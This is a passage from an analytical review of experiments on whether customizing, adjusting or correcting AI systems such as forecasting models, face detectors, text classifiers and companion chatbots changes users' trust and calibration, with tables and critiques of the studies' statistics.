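Before the mug markets, Kahneman and his co-authors ran practice markets in tokens that they had promised to redeem for a stated sum. Owners didn't overvalue these tokens or hesitate to sell them, and the number of trades was 91% of what standard economic theory predicted, compared with 31% for mugs and other goods. An AI's accuracy isn't stated in this way, so ownership has more room to distort a user's estimate of it.

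One result suggests that makers can form mistaken beliefs. Norton and colleagues asked another 14 students to fold origami cranes, bid on them and guess what the average student would bid. Their own bids averaged 19 cents and their guesses 21 cents, while outsiders in the main experiment had offered 5 cents for similar work. These students seem to have been not only fond of their cranes but also wrong about what others would pay for them. However, the sample was small, and misjudging other people's tastes is different from misjudging how well a thing works.

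Pelled tested directly whether people believe a message more after working on it. In three experiments, some participants read a paragraph recommending a health habit, while others put its scrambled pieces in order. The first two experiments used texts about sunscreen or flossing, and the third placed the sunscreen text on a mock health website. Participants said what the editing work was worth, rated the text on qualities such as logic and believability, and reported their attitude toward the habit.

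| Participants | Task | Fair pay for the editing | Rating of the text (out of 7) | Support for the habit (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 153 students | Read | $7.06 | 5.14 | 6.14 |
| | Assembled | $9.49 | 4.89 | 5.88 |
| 95 students | Read | $8.60 | 5.65 | 6.07 |
| | Assembled | $12.07 | 5.57 | 5.85 |
| 534 US adults | Read | $11.16 | 5.79 | 5.50 |
| | Assembled, easy | $13.21 | 5.95 | 5.48 |
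| | Assembled, difficult | $12.20 | 6.04 | 5.41 |

In every experiment, people who assembled the text put a higher price on the work, but their average support for the habit was slightly lower. None of the differences in support was statistically significant.

Pelled nevertheless concluded from the third experiment that effort increased agreement indirectly. People who did the difficult task rated the text more highly than those who only read it, and people who rated it more highly agreed with it more. But among people who gave the text similar ratings, those who did the difficult task agreed slightly less, so the two groups agreed about equally overall. The third experiment also let half the participants choose the website's colour scheme. Those participants rated the text slightly lower than the others did, so this customization did not make the text more credible.

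These experiments can't rule out an effect on belief. Most participants already favoured sunscreen and flossing, which left little room for persuasion, and putting someone else's sentences in order may not feel much like creating something. Work can change people's beliefs when it involves making an argument. Pelled describes a 1954 experiment in which people who improvised a persuasive speech moved further towards its position than people who listened to one. But users rarely have to argue that an assistant's answers are right when they set it up.

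The IKEA effect would cause overtrust only if the extra value a user places on her assistant raised her estimate of its accuracy by more than its accuracy improved. She might be fond of it and assume that it is good at everything. She might be proud of her instructions and overestimate how many errors they prevent. Or she might check its answers less often because finding a mistake would reflect badly on her own work, and so never learn how many it makes. All three are plausible, but the bids for boxes and the ratings of the dancing robot are not evidence for any of them.

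Researchers could test whether valuing an assistant leads people to trust it too much by giving everyone the same answers, some with planted errors, and asking what they would pay to keep the assistant. If setting it up raised that price but didn't lead people to accept more of the errors, it would have increased their attachment to the assistant without increasing their misplaced trust.

Attachment could still lead users to keep a less accurate assistant, even when they judge its accuracy correctly. Suppose our bookkeeper knows that her assistant is right 80% of the time and a rival 90%, but keeps her own because she has put months into it. Her calibration gap is zero, but she has twice as many errors to catch as she would with the rival.

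## Forecasts that users may adjust

Adjusting a machine's forecast takes much less work than assembling a storage box or training a Tetris player, but it can determine whether people use the machine at all. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people who know that an algorithm makes mistakes are more willing to use it if they can change its forecasts.

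### Predicting students' test scores

In the first experiment, 288 people predicted how 20 real American high school students had ranked on a standardized maths test, from the 1st percentile to the 99th. Participants saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's social and economic status and how many of the student's friends were not going to college. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts, and the researchers told everyone that these were off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

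Participants earned a $5 bonus if their average error was 5 percentiles or less. The bonus fell by $1 for each additional 5 percentiles of error, so anyone whose average error was more than 25 got no bonus. Before they began, most participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts and using their own for all 20 students. The researchers randomly varied how far people who chose the model could change its forecasts.

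| Changes allowed to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Up to 10 percentiles on every forecast | 76% |

A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could change them as they liked, so they had no such choice to make. All three groups that could make changes had smaller errors and earned more than the group that couldn't. Dietvorst and his co-authors found that this last group did worse because fewer of its members used the model, not because they were worse forecasters.

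A second experiment, with 816 people recruited online, tested how much control people needed. Among those who could not change the model's forecasts, 47% chose to use the model. Among those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10, 5 or 2 percentiles, 71%, 71% and 68% did. With about 200 people per group, the true difference between the loosest and tightest limits could be zero or as large as about 12 points. Participants didn't use all the adjustment they were allowed. Those with a limit of 2 percentiles moved the forecasts by 1.3 on average.

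The model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and a user who adjusted each one by 2 percentiles, always in the right direction, would reduce that error only to about 15.5. Yet allowing this adjustment raised use of the model by 21 points, so people were probably responding to having some control rather than to the small gain in accuracy.

### Why using the model more was not overtrust

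The model's forecasts were more accurate than the participants'. In a third experiment, 818 people made ten forecasts, learned how they had done and then chose a method for ten more. In the second round, people who relied on their own judgment were off by 24.5 percentiles on average, and people who used the model unchanged were off by 18.2. Those who adjusted the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles did about as well as the model (17.9), while those who adjusted them without limit did somewhat worse (20.3). These averages are an imperfect comparison because people chose their own methods. However, the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited adjustments, and those offered limited adjustments made smaller errors.

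Irlenbusch notes that greater use of an AI isn't by itself a sign of poor calibration. Here users made the mistake of refusing the model, and letting them adjust its forecasts partly corrected this.

Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, found much the same when they asked 280 people to predict hourly bike rentals. About 51% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, and 74% did when they could adjust them by up to 50 bikes. The average error was 128 bikes in the group that couldn't make changes, 110 in the group with limited adjustments and 100 in a group that saw every forecast and could change it freely. The model's average error was about 80, so even the best of these groups would have done better by using its forecasts unchanged. Still, 68 participants beat the model, and 67 of them had seen its predictions. Showing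 people charts of how the model worked made no detectable difference to how many chose it.

Letting people adjust the model's forecasts made them rely on it more without clearly making them trust it more. In the first two experiments on test scores, Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in the model and how large they thought its errors were. In one experiment, the option to adjust more than doubled the share of participants who chose the model, but answers differed little between groups in both, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the main effect.

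Beliefs did change in the third experiment, after people had spent a round using the model. Those who had been able to adjust it were more satisfied with the process and rated the model more highly relative to themselves. In the next round, 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been able to adjust it. Their higher opinion of the model was justified, since it outperformed them. But the comparison between the two groups isn't entirely fair, because people who couldn't adjust the model made no forecasts of their own in the first round and so never saw how large their errors would have been.

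### The same right with a worse model

If adjustments neither help nor hurt on average, the effect of the right to make them is:

change in average error = rise in the share using the model × (model's error − users' own error)

Suppose users are off by 24 percentiles on their own, and the right to adjust raises use of the model from 32% to 76%, as in the first experiment. If the model is off by 18 percentiles, the average error falls by 0.44 × (24 − 18), or 2.6 percentiles. If the model is off by 30, the average error rises by the same amount. The table also shows the average bonus under the first experiment's pay rule.

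| | Model off by 18 | Model off by 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without the right to adjust | 22.1 | 25.9 |
| Average error with it | 19.4 | 28.6 |
| Average bonus without the right to adjust | $1.32 | $0.68 |
| Average bonus with it | $1.76 | $0.24 |

People behave the same way in both columns, but in the second they lose almost two thirds of their bonus. Limited adjustments could recover some of it if users knew which forecasts were wrong.

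No participant in these experiments was given a model that forecast less accurately than they did, so it is unclear whether being able to adjust a worse model's forecasts would make it equally attractive. Dietvorst and his co-authors suspect that people might reject a much less accurate model. To do so, people would have to recognize that it was worse, and in the first two experiments participants knew the model's average error but not their own. Being able to adjust forecasts also made people more willing to use those of another person. In a further experiment, letting participants adjust forecasts by up to 5 percentiles raised the share using an algorithm from 46% to 69%, and the share using an earlier participant's forecasts from 21% to 41%. The researchers described both sources as off by 17.5 percentiles.

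Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, tested the case in between, where the algorithm is as accurate as the alternative. They gave 292 people, mostly students in Switzerland, the same test-score task. Participants chose between an algorithm's estimates and another person's, knowing that neither was more accurate on average. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to accept its answer, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. By the formula above, that increase could not improve accuracy, because the difference in error was zero. The adjustments themselves made the predictions worse on average. Participants were less likely to correct the recommendations with the largest errors than those with smaller ones, and tended to change them by less when they did.

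People who could adjust the forecasts were more confident in the predictions they submitted (48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who couldn't), but their predictions were no more accurate. Of the results on adjustable forecasts, this comes closest to showing misplaced trust, though participants may have been confident in their own corrections rather than in the algorithm. They also received no feedback, so they had no chance to learn that their changes weren't helping.

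### Control over how the algorithm works

Researchers distinguish outcome control, which means changing an algorithm's answer, from process control, which means changing how the algorithm arrives at it. Writing standing instructions for a chatbot or choosing its sources is process control, while rewriting a paragraph it has drafted is outcome control.

In a 2023 paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Cheng and Chouldechova compared process control with outcome control, using participants from two crowdsourcing sites. People were more willing to use a model when they could choose the algorithm trained to make the predictions, but not when they could change the information it used. Having both kinds of control reduced their reluctance no more than having one. The researchers also repeated an earlier test of outcome control and only partly confirmed its benefit.

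A 2021 experiment at Ostfalia University in Germany tested process control more narrowly. The 157 students forecast a share price over ten rounds and decided at the start whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a computer's. Of the students who had no influence over the computer, 44% chose it, compared with 69% of those who could adjust each of its forecasts by up to €5. Other students could decide once how much weight the computer would give to market sentiment, one of four factors behind the price. Of these, 58% chose the computer, which was not significantly more than among students with no influence.

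This does not show that people care only about the output. With 52 or 53 students per group, the 11-point difference between the two types of control could also be due to chance. The students knew that sentiment had only a moderate influence on the price, so they may have seen little value in the setting. Some of Cheng and Chouldechova's participants made a bigger decision when they chose the whole training algorithm.

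Process control may also affect how closely people check the results. According to earlier research reviewed in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), forecasters who can choose a model and its settings may be more satisfied and adjust its forecasts less. They don't always pick the best model but are often good at avoiding the worst. Fewer adjustments would help if the model is good, because people's changes often make its forecasts worse, but would leave mistakes uncorrected if they have set it up badly.

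Kilburn and Jackson (2025) tested whether people trust a decision aid more when they can customize it, and found no significant effect. Prior experience reduced trust. They presented the work in a poster, *Algorithm Aversion Persists*, at the annual convention of the Association for Psychological Science. The abstract gives neither the number of participants nor the size of the difference, so they may have missed a modest effect. The result is also compatible with the first two test-score experiments, where the effects on use were large but confidence in the model hardly changed.

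Our bookkeeper could always correct a chatbot's figure before putting it in her report, whether or not she had personalized the assistant, so the experiments that compare adjustable forecasts with fixed ones don't show how much her instructions add to her reliance on it. Cheng and Chouldechova's finding that process control adds nothing to outcome control is more relevant. It suggests that the instructions might not increase her reliance. But their participants were deciding whether to use a prediction model, and they hadn't spent months getting it to work the way they liked.

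### Advice that resembles the user's own choices

Personalization can also make an assistant behave more like its user. Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, tested whether people are more willing to follow an algorithm that approaches a problem as they do. In the study, 587 people played online games in which they chose among ten boxes 70 times. Each box paid a number of points that varied around its own average, and players earned more money for more points. They had to decide how long to explore unfamiliar boxes before settling on the one that seemed best.

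Participants first played three games alone, which showed how much each tended to explore. Most then played three more with an algorithm that recommended a box before every choice. The algorithm gave each box a score and recommended the highest:

score = expected points + φ × uncertainty about the box

A higher φ makes the algorithm explore little-known boxes more. The researchers randomly assigned each participant an algorithm with a φ of 0.4, 1.4 or 3.3. In simulations without a human player, the least and most exploratory versions performed equally well, averaging about 61 points per choice.

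People picked the recommended box in 57 of 70 choices with the least exploratory algorithm, but in 35 with the most exploratory one. These counts exaggerate the difference in influence, because a player who has settled on a good box will often agree with an algorithm that keeps recommending it. Bao and colleagues therefore used the first three games to estimate what each person would have chosen alone, and measured how much a recommendation changed that choice.

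Similarity did not make people more willing to follow the advice. They followed it most when the algorithm explored less than they did, and much less when its tendency to explore matched their own. The researchers suggest that people took consistent recommendations as a sign of expertise and exploratory ones as a sign of randomness. This is plausible, but they didn't test what participants thought the recommendations meant. Participants also influenced how consistent the advice was. When someone repeatedly ignored a suggestion to try an unfamiliar box, that box remained uncertain and the algorithm kept suggesting exploration, which probably made it look even less competent.

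Participants' opinions of the algorithms did not match the quality of the advice. They rated the least exploratory version more helpful than the most exploratory (0.67 versus 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1), although they did not earn significantly different numbers of points with the two. People who judge an assistant by its consistency could also trust one that gives the same wrong answer every time.

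## A face detector that users correct

People are more willing to use a forecasting model if they can change its forecasts, but having to correct a model's mistakes can lower their opinion of it. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan asked 153 people to check a system that looked for human faces in photographs. Those who corrected its mistakes, believing it would learn from the corrections, trusted it less and thought it less accurate than those who only marked the mistakes.

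Research on human teams had suggested the opposite. People trusted a team leader more, and were more confident that the team had made the right decision, if the leader considered their suggestions. Their trust fell when the leader ignored them. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), which extends the earlier study, cites this research.

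### Ninety photographs and 18 mistakes

Participants looked at three rounds of 30 photographs. The system drew a box around everything it identified as a face. It got 18 of the 90 photographs wrong, by missing a face or drawing a box around something else, so it was right 80% of the time. Its accuracy rose from round to round for some participants and stayed level or fell for others, but the total was always 18 mistakes.

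The face detector was simulated with boxes the researchers had drawn in advance, so users' corrections couldn't increase trust by improving the system.

Half of the participants only marked the detector's results for each photograph as right or wrong. The researchers told them their answers would go to the research team for quality control. The other half also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told this half that the system would learn from their corrections and made them wait 45 seconds between rounds while it supposedly updated itself.

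People who corrected the boxes gave lower estimates of the system's accuracy (F(1,147) = 6.99, generalized eta squared 0.035) and trusted it less (F(1,147) = 7.61, generalized eta squared 0.049). This held even when the system improved. The F statistic compares the difference between groups with the variation among people within each group. Chance alone would produce values this large less than 1% of the time.

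Generalized eta squared describes the size of an effect. It is the share of the variation in people's answers that goes with one treatment, leaving out variation that the experimenters created in other ways. Correcting the boxes accounted for 3.5% of the variation in accuracy estimates and 4.9% of the variation in trust, so most of the differences between people had other causes. With two groups of equal size, the share converts roughly into d, the measure that Pelled used for the IKEA effect:

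d = 2 × √(share ÷ (1 − share))

This gives modest effect sizes of about 0.38 for estimated accuracy and 0.45 for trust. If trust ratings follow a bell curve, about 67% of the people who only marked photographs trusted the system more than the average person who corrected it did.

A lower estimate can be closer to the system's true accuracy or further from it. If people who marked photographs put the system's accuracy at 87% and people who corrected the system put it at 80%, correcting would have improved calibration. If the estimates were 80% and 73%, correcting would have made it worse. The statistical test compares the groups with each other and not with the true figure, so it can't distinguish these cases. Honeycutt and colleagues describe the people who corrected the system as underestimating it, which would make their calibration gap negative.

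The experiment also didn't measure reliance. Participants could see for themselves whether a box surrounded a face, so they never had to depend on the system's answer.

### Memorable mistakes or tedious work

Honeycutt and colleagues think that correcting a mistake makes it easier to remember. A user who only marks a mistake can move on at once, but a user who corrects it has to find the missed face and draw a box around it. When the second user later estimates the system's accuracy, those mistakes may come to mind more readily than the 72 photographs the system got right. Psychologists call this availability bias, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

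Correcting boxes is also tedious, and irritation may have made participants judge the system more harshly. Honeycutt and colleagues cite studies in which giving users more control increased their mental effort and made them less engaged. Similarly, people rated Sun and Sundar's robot lower because setting it up was a burden.

If memory explains the drop in trust, people who correct a system should recall more of its mistakes than people who don't. Redrawing boxes that were already right should lower trust as much as correcting wrong ones if the cause is tedium. An experimenter could test this by having one group correct mistakes while another traces the same number of correct boxes.

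Disappointment is another possible explanation. The people who corrected the system expected it to learn, but most of them then saw it make as many mistakes as before, or more. The 2020 experiment couldn't separate the effect of disappointment from the effect of correcting, because the same people made the corrections and expected the system to learn. However, those whose system did improve had little apparent reason to be disappointed.

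### Correcting without expecting the system to learn

The first of the three experiments in the 2026 paper tested the effect of correcting the detector separately from the effect of being told that it learns. It had 107 participants and used the same kind of photographs, with the detector's accuracy fixed at 80% in every round. Some participants marked the photographs, and others corrected the detector's results. Within each group, the researchers told some people that the detector was learning and others that it was not.

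Telling people that the system was learning made no detectable difference to their accuracy estimates or their trust, which is evidence against disappointment as an explanation. However, the people told this weren't fully convinced, and agreed only mildly that the system used their feedback correctly (4.7 out of 7 on average).

The evidence that correcting lowers trust was weaker than in 2020. Accuracy estimates were again lower among people who corrected the boxes, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. (Honeycutt and colleagues give p = 0.050, though their F of 3.71 corresponds to about 0.057.) These people also viewed the system's change over the three rounds more negatively, and this difference was barely significant. Trust did not differ significantly. Honeycutt and colleagues write in the abstract that correcting lowered both trust and perceived accuracy on this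 kind of task, which is true of their 2020 results but not of the new analysis.

The new result doesn't refute the old one, because an experiment with 107 people would miss an effect on trust as large as the one in 2020 about a third of the time. The difference in estimated accuracy was also nearly as large as before, relative to how much people varied. But the two experiments aren't independent. The researchers reused the 2020 data for two of the four groups, the people who only marked photographs for quality control and the people who corrected a system they thought was learning, and recruited new participants for the other two. If correcting had mattered more among people who expected the system to learn, the researchers couldn't have distinguished this from a difference between the old and new participants.

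All four groups had one thing in common. Their estimates fell between the first round and the last, although the system's accuracy never changed.

### Feedback that is partly a matter of opinion

In the other two experiments, a classifier sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and listed the five words that contributed most to each decision. Honeycutt and colleagues trained it only on the early parts of the books and assigned three words to the wrong subject, so that "hardware", for example, counted toward history. The classifier was correct on 80% of the passages in each of three rounds.

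One group gave the system no feedback and believed they were checking its work for quality control. Another corrected its classifications and rated how relevant its five words were. A third group did the same and also replaced and reordered the words to make their own list. The researchers told both feedback groups the system would learn between rounds, but again it didn't.

Whether a box contains a face is a matter of fact, but sensible people can disagree about which five words best show that a passage is about history. Honeycutt and colleagues expected participants to feel that choosing the words was less like fixing a faulty product and more like teaching it their own way of thinking.

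The second textbook experiment used students instead of online workers and varied the order of the passages. The table compares all three experiments. "More feedback" means correcting boxes in the face experiment and giving either kind of feedback in the textbook experiments.

| | Faces | Textbooks, online workers | Textbooks, students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 107 | 144 | 94 |
| Items per round | 30 | 15 | 15 |
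| Effect of more feedback on estimated accuracy | Lower, but not significant (p = 0.050) | None detected (p = 0.389) | None detected (p = 0.422) |
| Effect of more feedback on trust | None detected | None detected (p = 0.431) | None detected (p = 0.226) |
| Estimates from first to last round | Fell | Rose | Rose |
| Share of variation linked to the round | 2.2% | 16.6% | 4.5% |

Honeycutt and colleagues conclude that correcting an AI lowers people's opinion of it when answers are objectively right or wrong, but not when the feedback is a matter of opinion. The evidence that correcting lowers opinion comes mostly from the 2020 experiment. The claim about matters of opinion depends on a failure to find an effect, and the student experiment, with only about 31 people per group, would more often than not have missed an effect as large as the one in 2020.

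The experiments also differed in more than subjectivity, as the researchers acknowledge. The textbook system explained its decisions, while the face detector didn't. Whether a passage comes from a history book is also as much a matter of fact as whether a photograph contains a face. The group that mainly corrected classifications was fixing objective mistakes, but trusted the system no less than the people who gave it no feedback. Perhaps choosing the right subject was too easy for mistakes to be memorable.

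A simpler explanation may be that people in the face experiment did extra work only when the system was wrong. People who chose their own words could spend as much effort on passages the system had classified correctly, so its mistakes may not have stood out. This would fit the memory explanation without appealing to opinion. It fits the tedium explanation less well, since choosing and ranking words for up to 45 passages is probably more tiresome than correcting 18 photographs.

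People's estimates of the textbook system's accuracy rose even when they gave no feedback, so feedback can't have been the only cause. Anyone whose estimate rises while accuracy stays at 80% must be wrong in at least one round. The rise was smaller among the students, which suggests that the fixed order of passages in the earlier experiment caused some of the rise there, though the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

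### Trusting a model because it will improve

*No Explainability without Accountability*, a 2020 paper by Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, found that giving feedback could raise trust. Participants imagined sorting their boss's email with a model that labelled messages as being about hockey or baseball, and each reviewed 20 emails. Depending on their group, they gave the model no feedback, confirmed or corrected its labels, or named the three words they thought most useful for classifying each email. Half also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three words that had influenced the model most.

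The researchers ran the experiment once with a weak model (178 participants), which labeled 15 of the 20 emails correctly, and once with a strong model (180 participants), which labeled 18 correctly. They told participants that the model would use their feedback only after the last email. All participants also told the researchers which label they thought was correct for each email, and over 90% of these answers were right, so people who gave the model no feedback could still notice its mistakes.

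With the weak model, both kinds of feedback raised trust and reduced frustration. Explanations lowered trust and increased frustration, apparently because they revealed how poor the model's reasoning was. Among people who saw explanations but couldn't give feedback, 73% said they would find the model frustrating to use, compared with 23% of those who named words and saw no explanations.

Naming words raised trust, but people who did it also rated the weak model as less accurate than people who gave no feedback did. For accuracy, people were asked whether the model could tell hockey from baseball, and for trust, whether they would trust it to sort their boss's emails. They may have answered the first question about the model as it was and the second about how it would be later, since someone who had just spent 20 minutes teaching a poor model could reasonably expect it to improve soon.

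She would have been right, because when Smith-Renner and colleagues later applied each person's feedback to the weak model, its average accuracy rose from 76.5% to 83.6% with corrected labels and to 86.2% with suggested words. At least some of the additional trust was therefore justified. In the face experiments, by contrast, people rated their trust after the system had supposedly updated itself twice and they had seen the results.

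Feedback had less effect on the strong model, which had little room to improve. Its accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.1% with corrected labels and 95.8% with suggested words. Feedback had no overall effect on how much people trusted this model or how accurate they thought it was. But among people who saw no explanations, those who suggested words trusted the model less than those who gave no feedback. They may have resented being asked for detailed advice without knowing why the model needed it.

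Of the participants who gave the weak model no feedback, 47% still expected it to do better on new emails. Smith-Renner and colleagues also showed everyone an email that this model had mislabeled and asked how the model would label it now. The table gives the share who expected the correct label this time.

| | No feedback | Corrected labels | Named words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 63% | 80% | 90% |
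| Explanation | 43% | 86% | 73% |

Explanations didn't detectably raise people's expectations that the model would improve, although Smith-Renner and colleagues had suspected that a model that explained itself would seem able to reflect on its mistakes. Many participants seem to have already believed that such systems improve. One wrote that they "just get better at what they do the more they do them". Only 13% of those who gave the weak model no feedback pointed out that it had nothing to learn from. Some of the others may have made the more reasonable mistake of assuming that the labels they gave the researchers would also reach the model.

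The same belief could cause overtrust in a chatbot, because a correction carries over to later conversations only if the software saves it or the user adds it to her instructions. Suppose a user correctly believes that her assistant is right 80% of the time. If she spends months correcting it and comes to believe that it is right 90% of the time, although none of the corrections carried over, her calibration gap has grown from zero to 10 points. She would have made the same mistake if she had used it without ever correcting it.

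### Teaching an assistant one's taste

Much of what people teach an assistant is a matter of taste, such as how long its answers should be or which jokes to avoid. When our bookkeeper corrects a sum, she learns that her assistant gets sums wrong, but she learns nothing about its arithmetic by asking for shorter tables. If Honeycutt and colleagues are right, months of adjusting an assistant's style wouldn't make her more wary of it, even if it made as many mistakes as one she had to correct every day.

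Teaching a system one's taste can also change how good its output seems. Honeycutt and colleagues describe a study of software that recommended academic papers to cite. Users who could adjust how the software weighed different factors rated the same recommendations as more relevant, and tended to accept one right after making an adjustment. But relevance is partly for the user to decide, so the higher ratings weren't clearly wrong in the way that overestimating how many faces a detector found would be.

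The email experiments suggest that feedback based on opinion can sometimes hurt an AI's reputation. Naming the three most useful words in an email lowered the perceived accuracy of the weak email model, while the very similar task of choosing the five most relevant words in a textbook passage had no detectable effect on the perceived accuracy of the textbook classifier. The two systems were wrong about equally often, on 25% of emails and 20% of passages, so the number of mistakes doesn't obviously explain the difference. In both cases people could easily check the answer, whereas someone who adjusts an assistant's tone, or refines an agent in an interview until it sounds like her, often has no such answer to check.

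## Chatbots that users customize

Researchers who study customized chatbots usually test them on small talk or emotional support, where answers are hard to mark right or wrong. Participants choose a chatbot's name, looks or personality, talk to it for a few minutes and fill in a questionnaire. These experiments can show whether customizing a chatbot makes people like or trust it more, but not whether they accept more of its mistakes.

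### A name, a nationality and a hobby

In *Make your own* (Wald, Heyselaar and Bosse, 2021), 81 people customized a chatbot and 90 others talked to a standard one. The customizers chose its name, gender, skin tone, eye and hair colour, nationality (English, Dutch or German) and an interest such as music or sports. Everyone then spent ten minutes discussing personal interests with Mitsuku, an older chatbot built for casual conversation. Mitsuku had no settings for these choices, so a researcher rewrote its messages behind the scenes to match them.

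Customizers rated their trust in the chatbot at 3.68 out of 7 on average and the other group rated theirs at 3.32, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.163). Customizers did find the chatbot more human-like (d = 0.42), which would put the average customizer above about 66% of the other group in anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to a machine.

Wald and colleagues say that both versions of the chatbot gave the same human cues, but the two groups did not read identical messages. People talked freely, and someone had edited what the customizers read. The editing may explain some of the extra human-likeness. Users also had no errors to catch, because the chatbot expressed personal tastes, such as a love of football, which can't be right or wrong.

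Wald and colleagues wanted to build on a 2007 experiment by Xiao, Stasko and Catrambone. In that experiment, participants reported their preferences after hearing that the system would use them to find the most suitable on-screen agent, but the agent was not actually customized. They still rated it as more likeable, trustworthy and useful than people with a generic agent did. Believing that the agent was customized made more difference to the ratings than whether it looked professional or like a cartoon.

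### Why the indirect effect is weak evidence

Although trust did not differ significantly between their two groups, Wald and colleagues concluded that customization had influenced it through anthropomorphism. They estimated this indirect effect at 0.344 points of trust, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.58. Customizers scored 0.40 higher on human-likeness, so the estimate implies that each additional unit of human-likeness went with about 0.86 points more trust:

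0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.34

The indirect effect through human-likeness, 0.34 points, is nearly as large as the total difference in trust between the groups, 0.36 points, but only the indirect effect was statistically significant. Trust varied widely among participants, which makes a comparison of the two group averages imprecise. Calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the total difference runs from about −0.11 to 0.83. The indirect estimate avoids much of this noise by using the strong relationship between human-likeness and trust among individual participants.

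That precision depends on assuming that seeing the chatbot as human caused people to trust it. Someone who enjoyed the conversation might have rated the chatbot highly on everything, and someone who trusted it for another reason might then have described it as more human. Wald and colleagues suspected that their measures of human-likeness and closeness partly captured the same thing. If half of the relationship between human-likeness and trust came from a general good mood unrelated to customizing, the indirect effect would fall from 0.34 to 0.17.

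Comparing the randomly assigned groups does not require such an assumption, so it is the better test of whether customization raised trust, but the result was inconclusive. If the true difference were 0.36 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about a third of the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require roughly 300 people per group. Wald and colleagues expected a larger effect and planned for 249 people in total, but ended up with 171.

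### The same settings without the choice

In Chen's *Tailoring Your AI Friend*, 85 people chose the name, gender and personality of a companion chatbot, and 82 others received chatbots with settings that the first group had chosen (a yoked control). Even with the same settings, the chatbots' messages would have depended on what each person said.

Chen found that being able to choose indirectly improved people's perceptions of the chatbot and increased their enjoyment and their intention to use it again. The mediating factors were people's sense of having customized the chatbot, of control and of identity, their perceived similarity to the chatbot, and the way it departed from their expectations. Each of these factors raises the same difficulty as human-likeness did in the Mitsuku experiment.

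A yoked control also can't separate the effect of choosing from the effect of a good match, so people may have enjoyed the chatbot more because it suited them. Enjoying a companion's conversation is also different from believing what it says, and a chatbot that only keeps people company gives few answers that anyone could check for accuracy.

### Attachment and human-likeness

Hu, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues (2026) measured trust more directly in *The Impact Of Customising Anthropomorphic Conversational Agents On Users’ Trusting Beliefs*, an experiment with 254 people, some of whom could customize the human-like features of a chatbot for managing stress. Customizing made the chatbot seem more human. The researchers had expected the opposite, based on theory, perhaps because picking a personality from a menu reminds users that they are dealing with a program. Customizing also increased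 emotional attachment, and attachment and perceived humanness together accounted for differences in how trustworthy people believed the chatbot to be.

Attachment to a chatbot could plausibly lead users to overtrust it, since people may give the benefit of the doubt to something they are fond of. But much of the trust in a stress coach could come from believing that it means well, which doesn't require believing that it knows a lot. It is also hard to judge whether that trust is excessive, because advice about stress seldom has an agreed right answer.

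Customizing a chatbot can increase rapport without significantly changing trust or how human the chatbot seems. In *The Adaptation Paradox* (Brandt and Wang, 2025), 162 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for ten minutes. Some first described an avatar, such as an owl in reading glasses, for an image generator to draw. Others picked a ready-made animal, and the rest had no avatar. Those who described their own avatar felt more rapport with the chatbot than those who picked a ready-made one (3.96 versus 3.53 out of 5). Neither trust (p = 0.089) nor human-likeness (p = 0.470) differed significantly among the three groups.

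Even the result for rapport is fragile. Neither avatar group differed significantly from the people who had no avatar, so picking from a gallery may have reduced rapport as much as creating an avatar increased it. Rapport was also one of seven outcomes, and its p-value of 0.013 would not pass a strict correction for testing that many, which requires a value below about 0.007. The avatars were animals, and creating one may do less to make a chatbot seem human than giving the chatbot a nationality and a favourite sport.

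Brandt and Wang also tested chatbots that personalized themselves. Half of the chatbots continually adjusted their style to the user's choice of small words, such as pronouns and articles, without telling the user. Users rated these chatbots as less adaptive than chatbots with a steady style (3.74 versus 4.14 out of 5), and found them less satisfying and less human. Brandt and Wang suggest that the shifts in style made the chatbot seem incoherent. If so, adaptation that users can't see may bring none of the goodwill that comes from customizing a chatbot themselves.

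People may also feel that something is theirs without having shaped it. In *Vibe Interventions* (2026), an experiment on AI-generated apps for changing habits, participants felt more ownership of an app tailored to their profile than of an untailored one. Helping to design the app increased the mental demand on participants and lowered their sense of ownership, which is hard to reconcile with the IKEA effect. The researchers suggest that people felt the app was theirs because they recognized themselves in it. If so, an assistant that a company's software fitted to a user might feel like hers as readily as one she had set up.

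Some studies find that trust rises but can't show that customization caused it. In *From Fixed to Flexible*, Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 60 people sliders to adjust eight traits of a GPT-4.1 chatbot, including vibrancy, neuroticism and subservience. Some participants couldn't always tell when a slider had moved by a notch or two. They talked to the chatbot about a deadline, a team project and a nightmare. Beforehand, participants rated their trust in automated agents in general at 3.57 out of 5. Afterwards, they rated their trust in the chatbot at 3.85. Everyone had sliders, so trust might have risen as much without them. As in the Tetris study, people may also think better of one pleasant program than of automation as a whole.

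### Forgiving a mistake and missing it

Of the four experiments in which some people customized a chatbot's identity or behaviour and others did not, only *Exploring the Impact of User-Participated Customization in Experiencing Chatbot Failure* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2024) was designed to study what happens when the chatbot goes wrong. According to a summary by Skjuve and colleagues, people who had customized the chatbot felt a stronger sense of ownership and were more forgiving of its failures.

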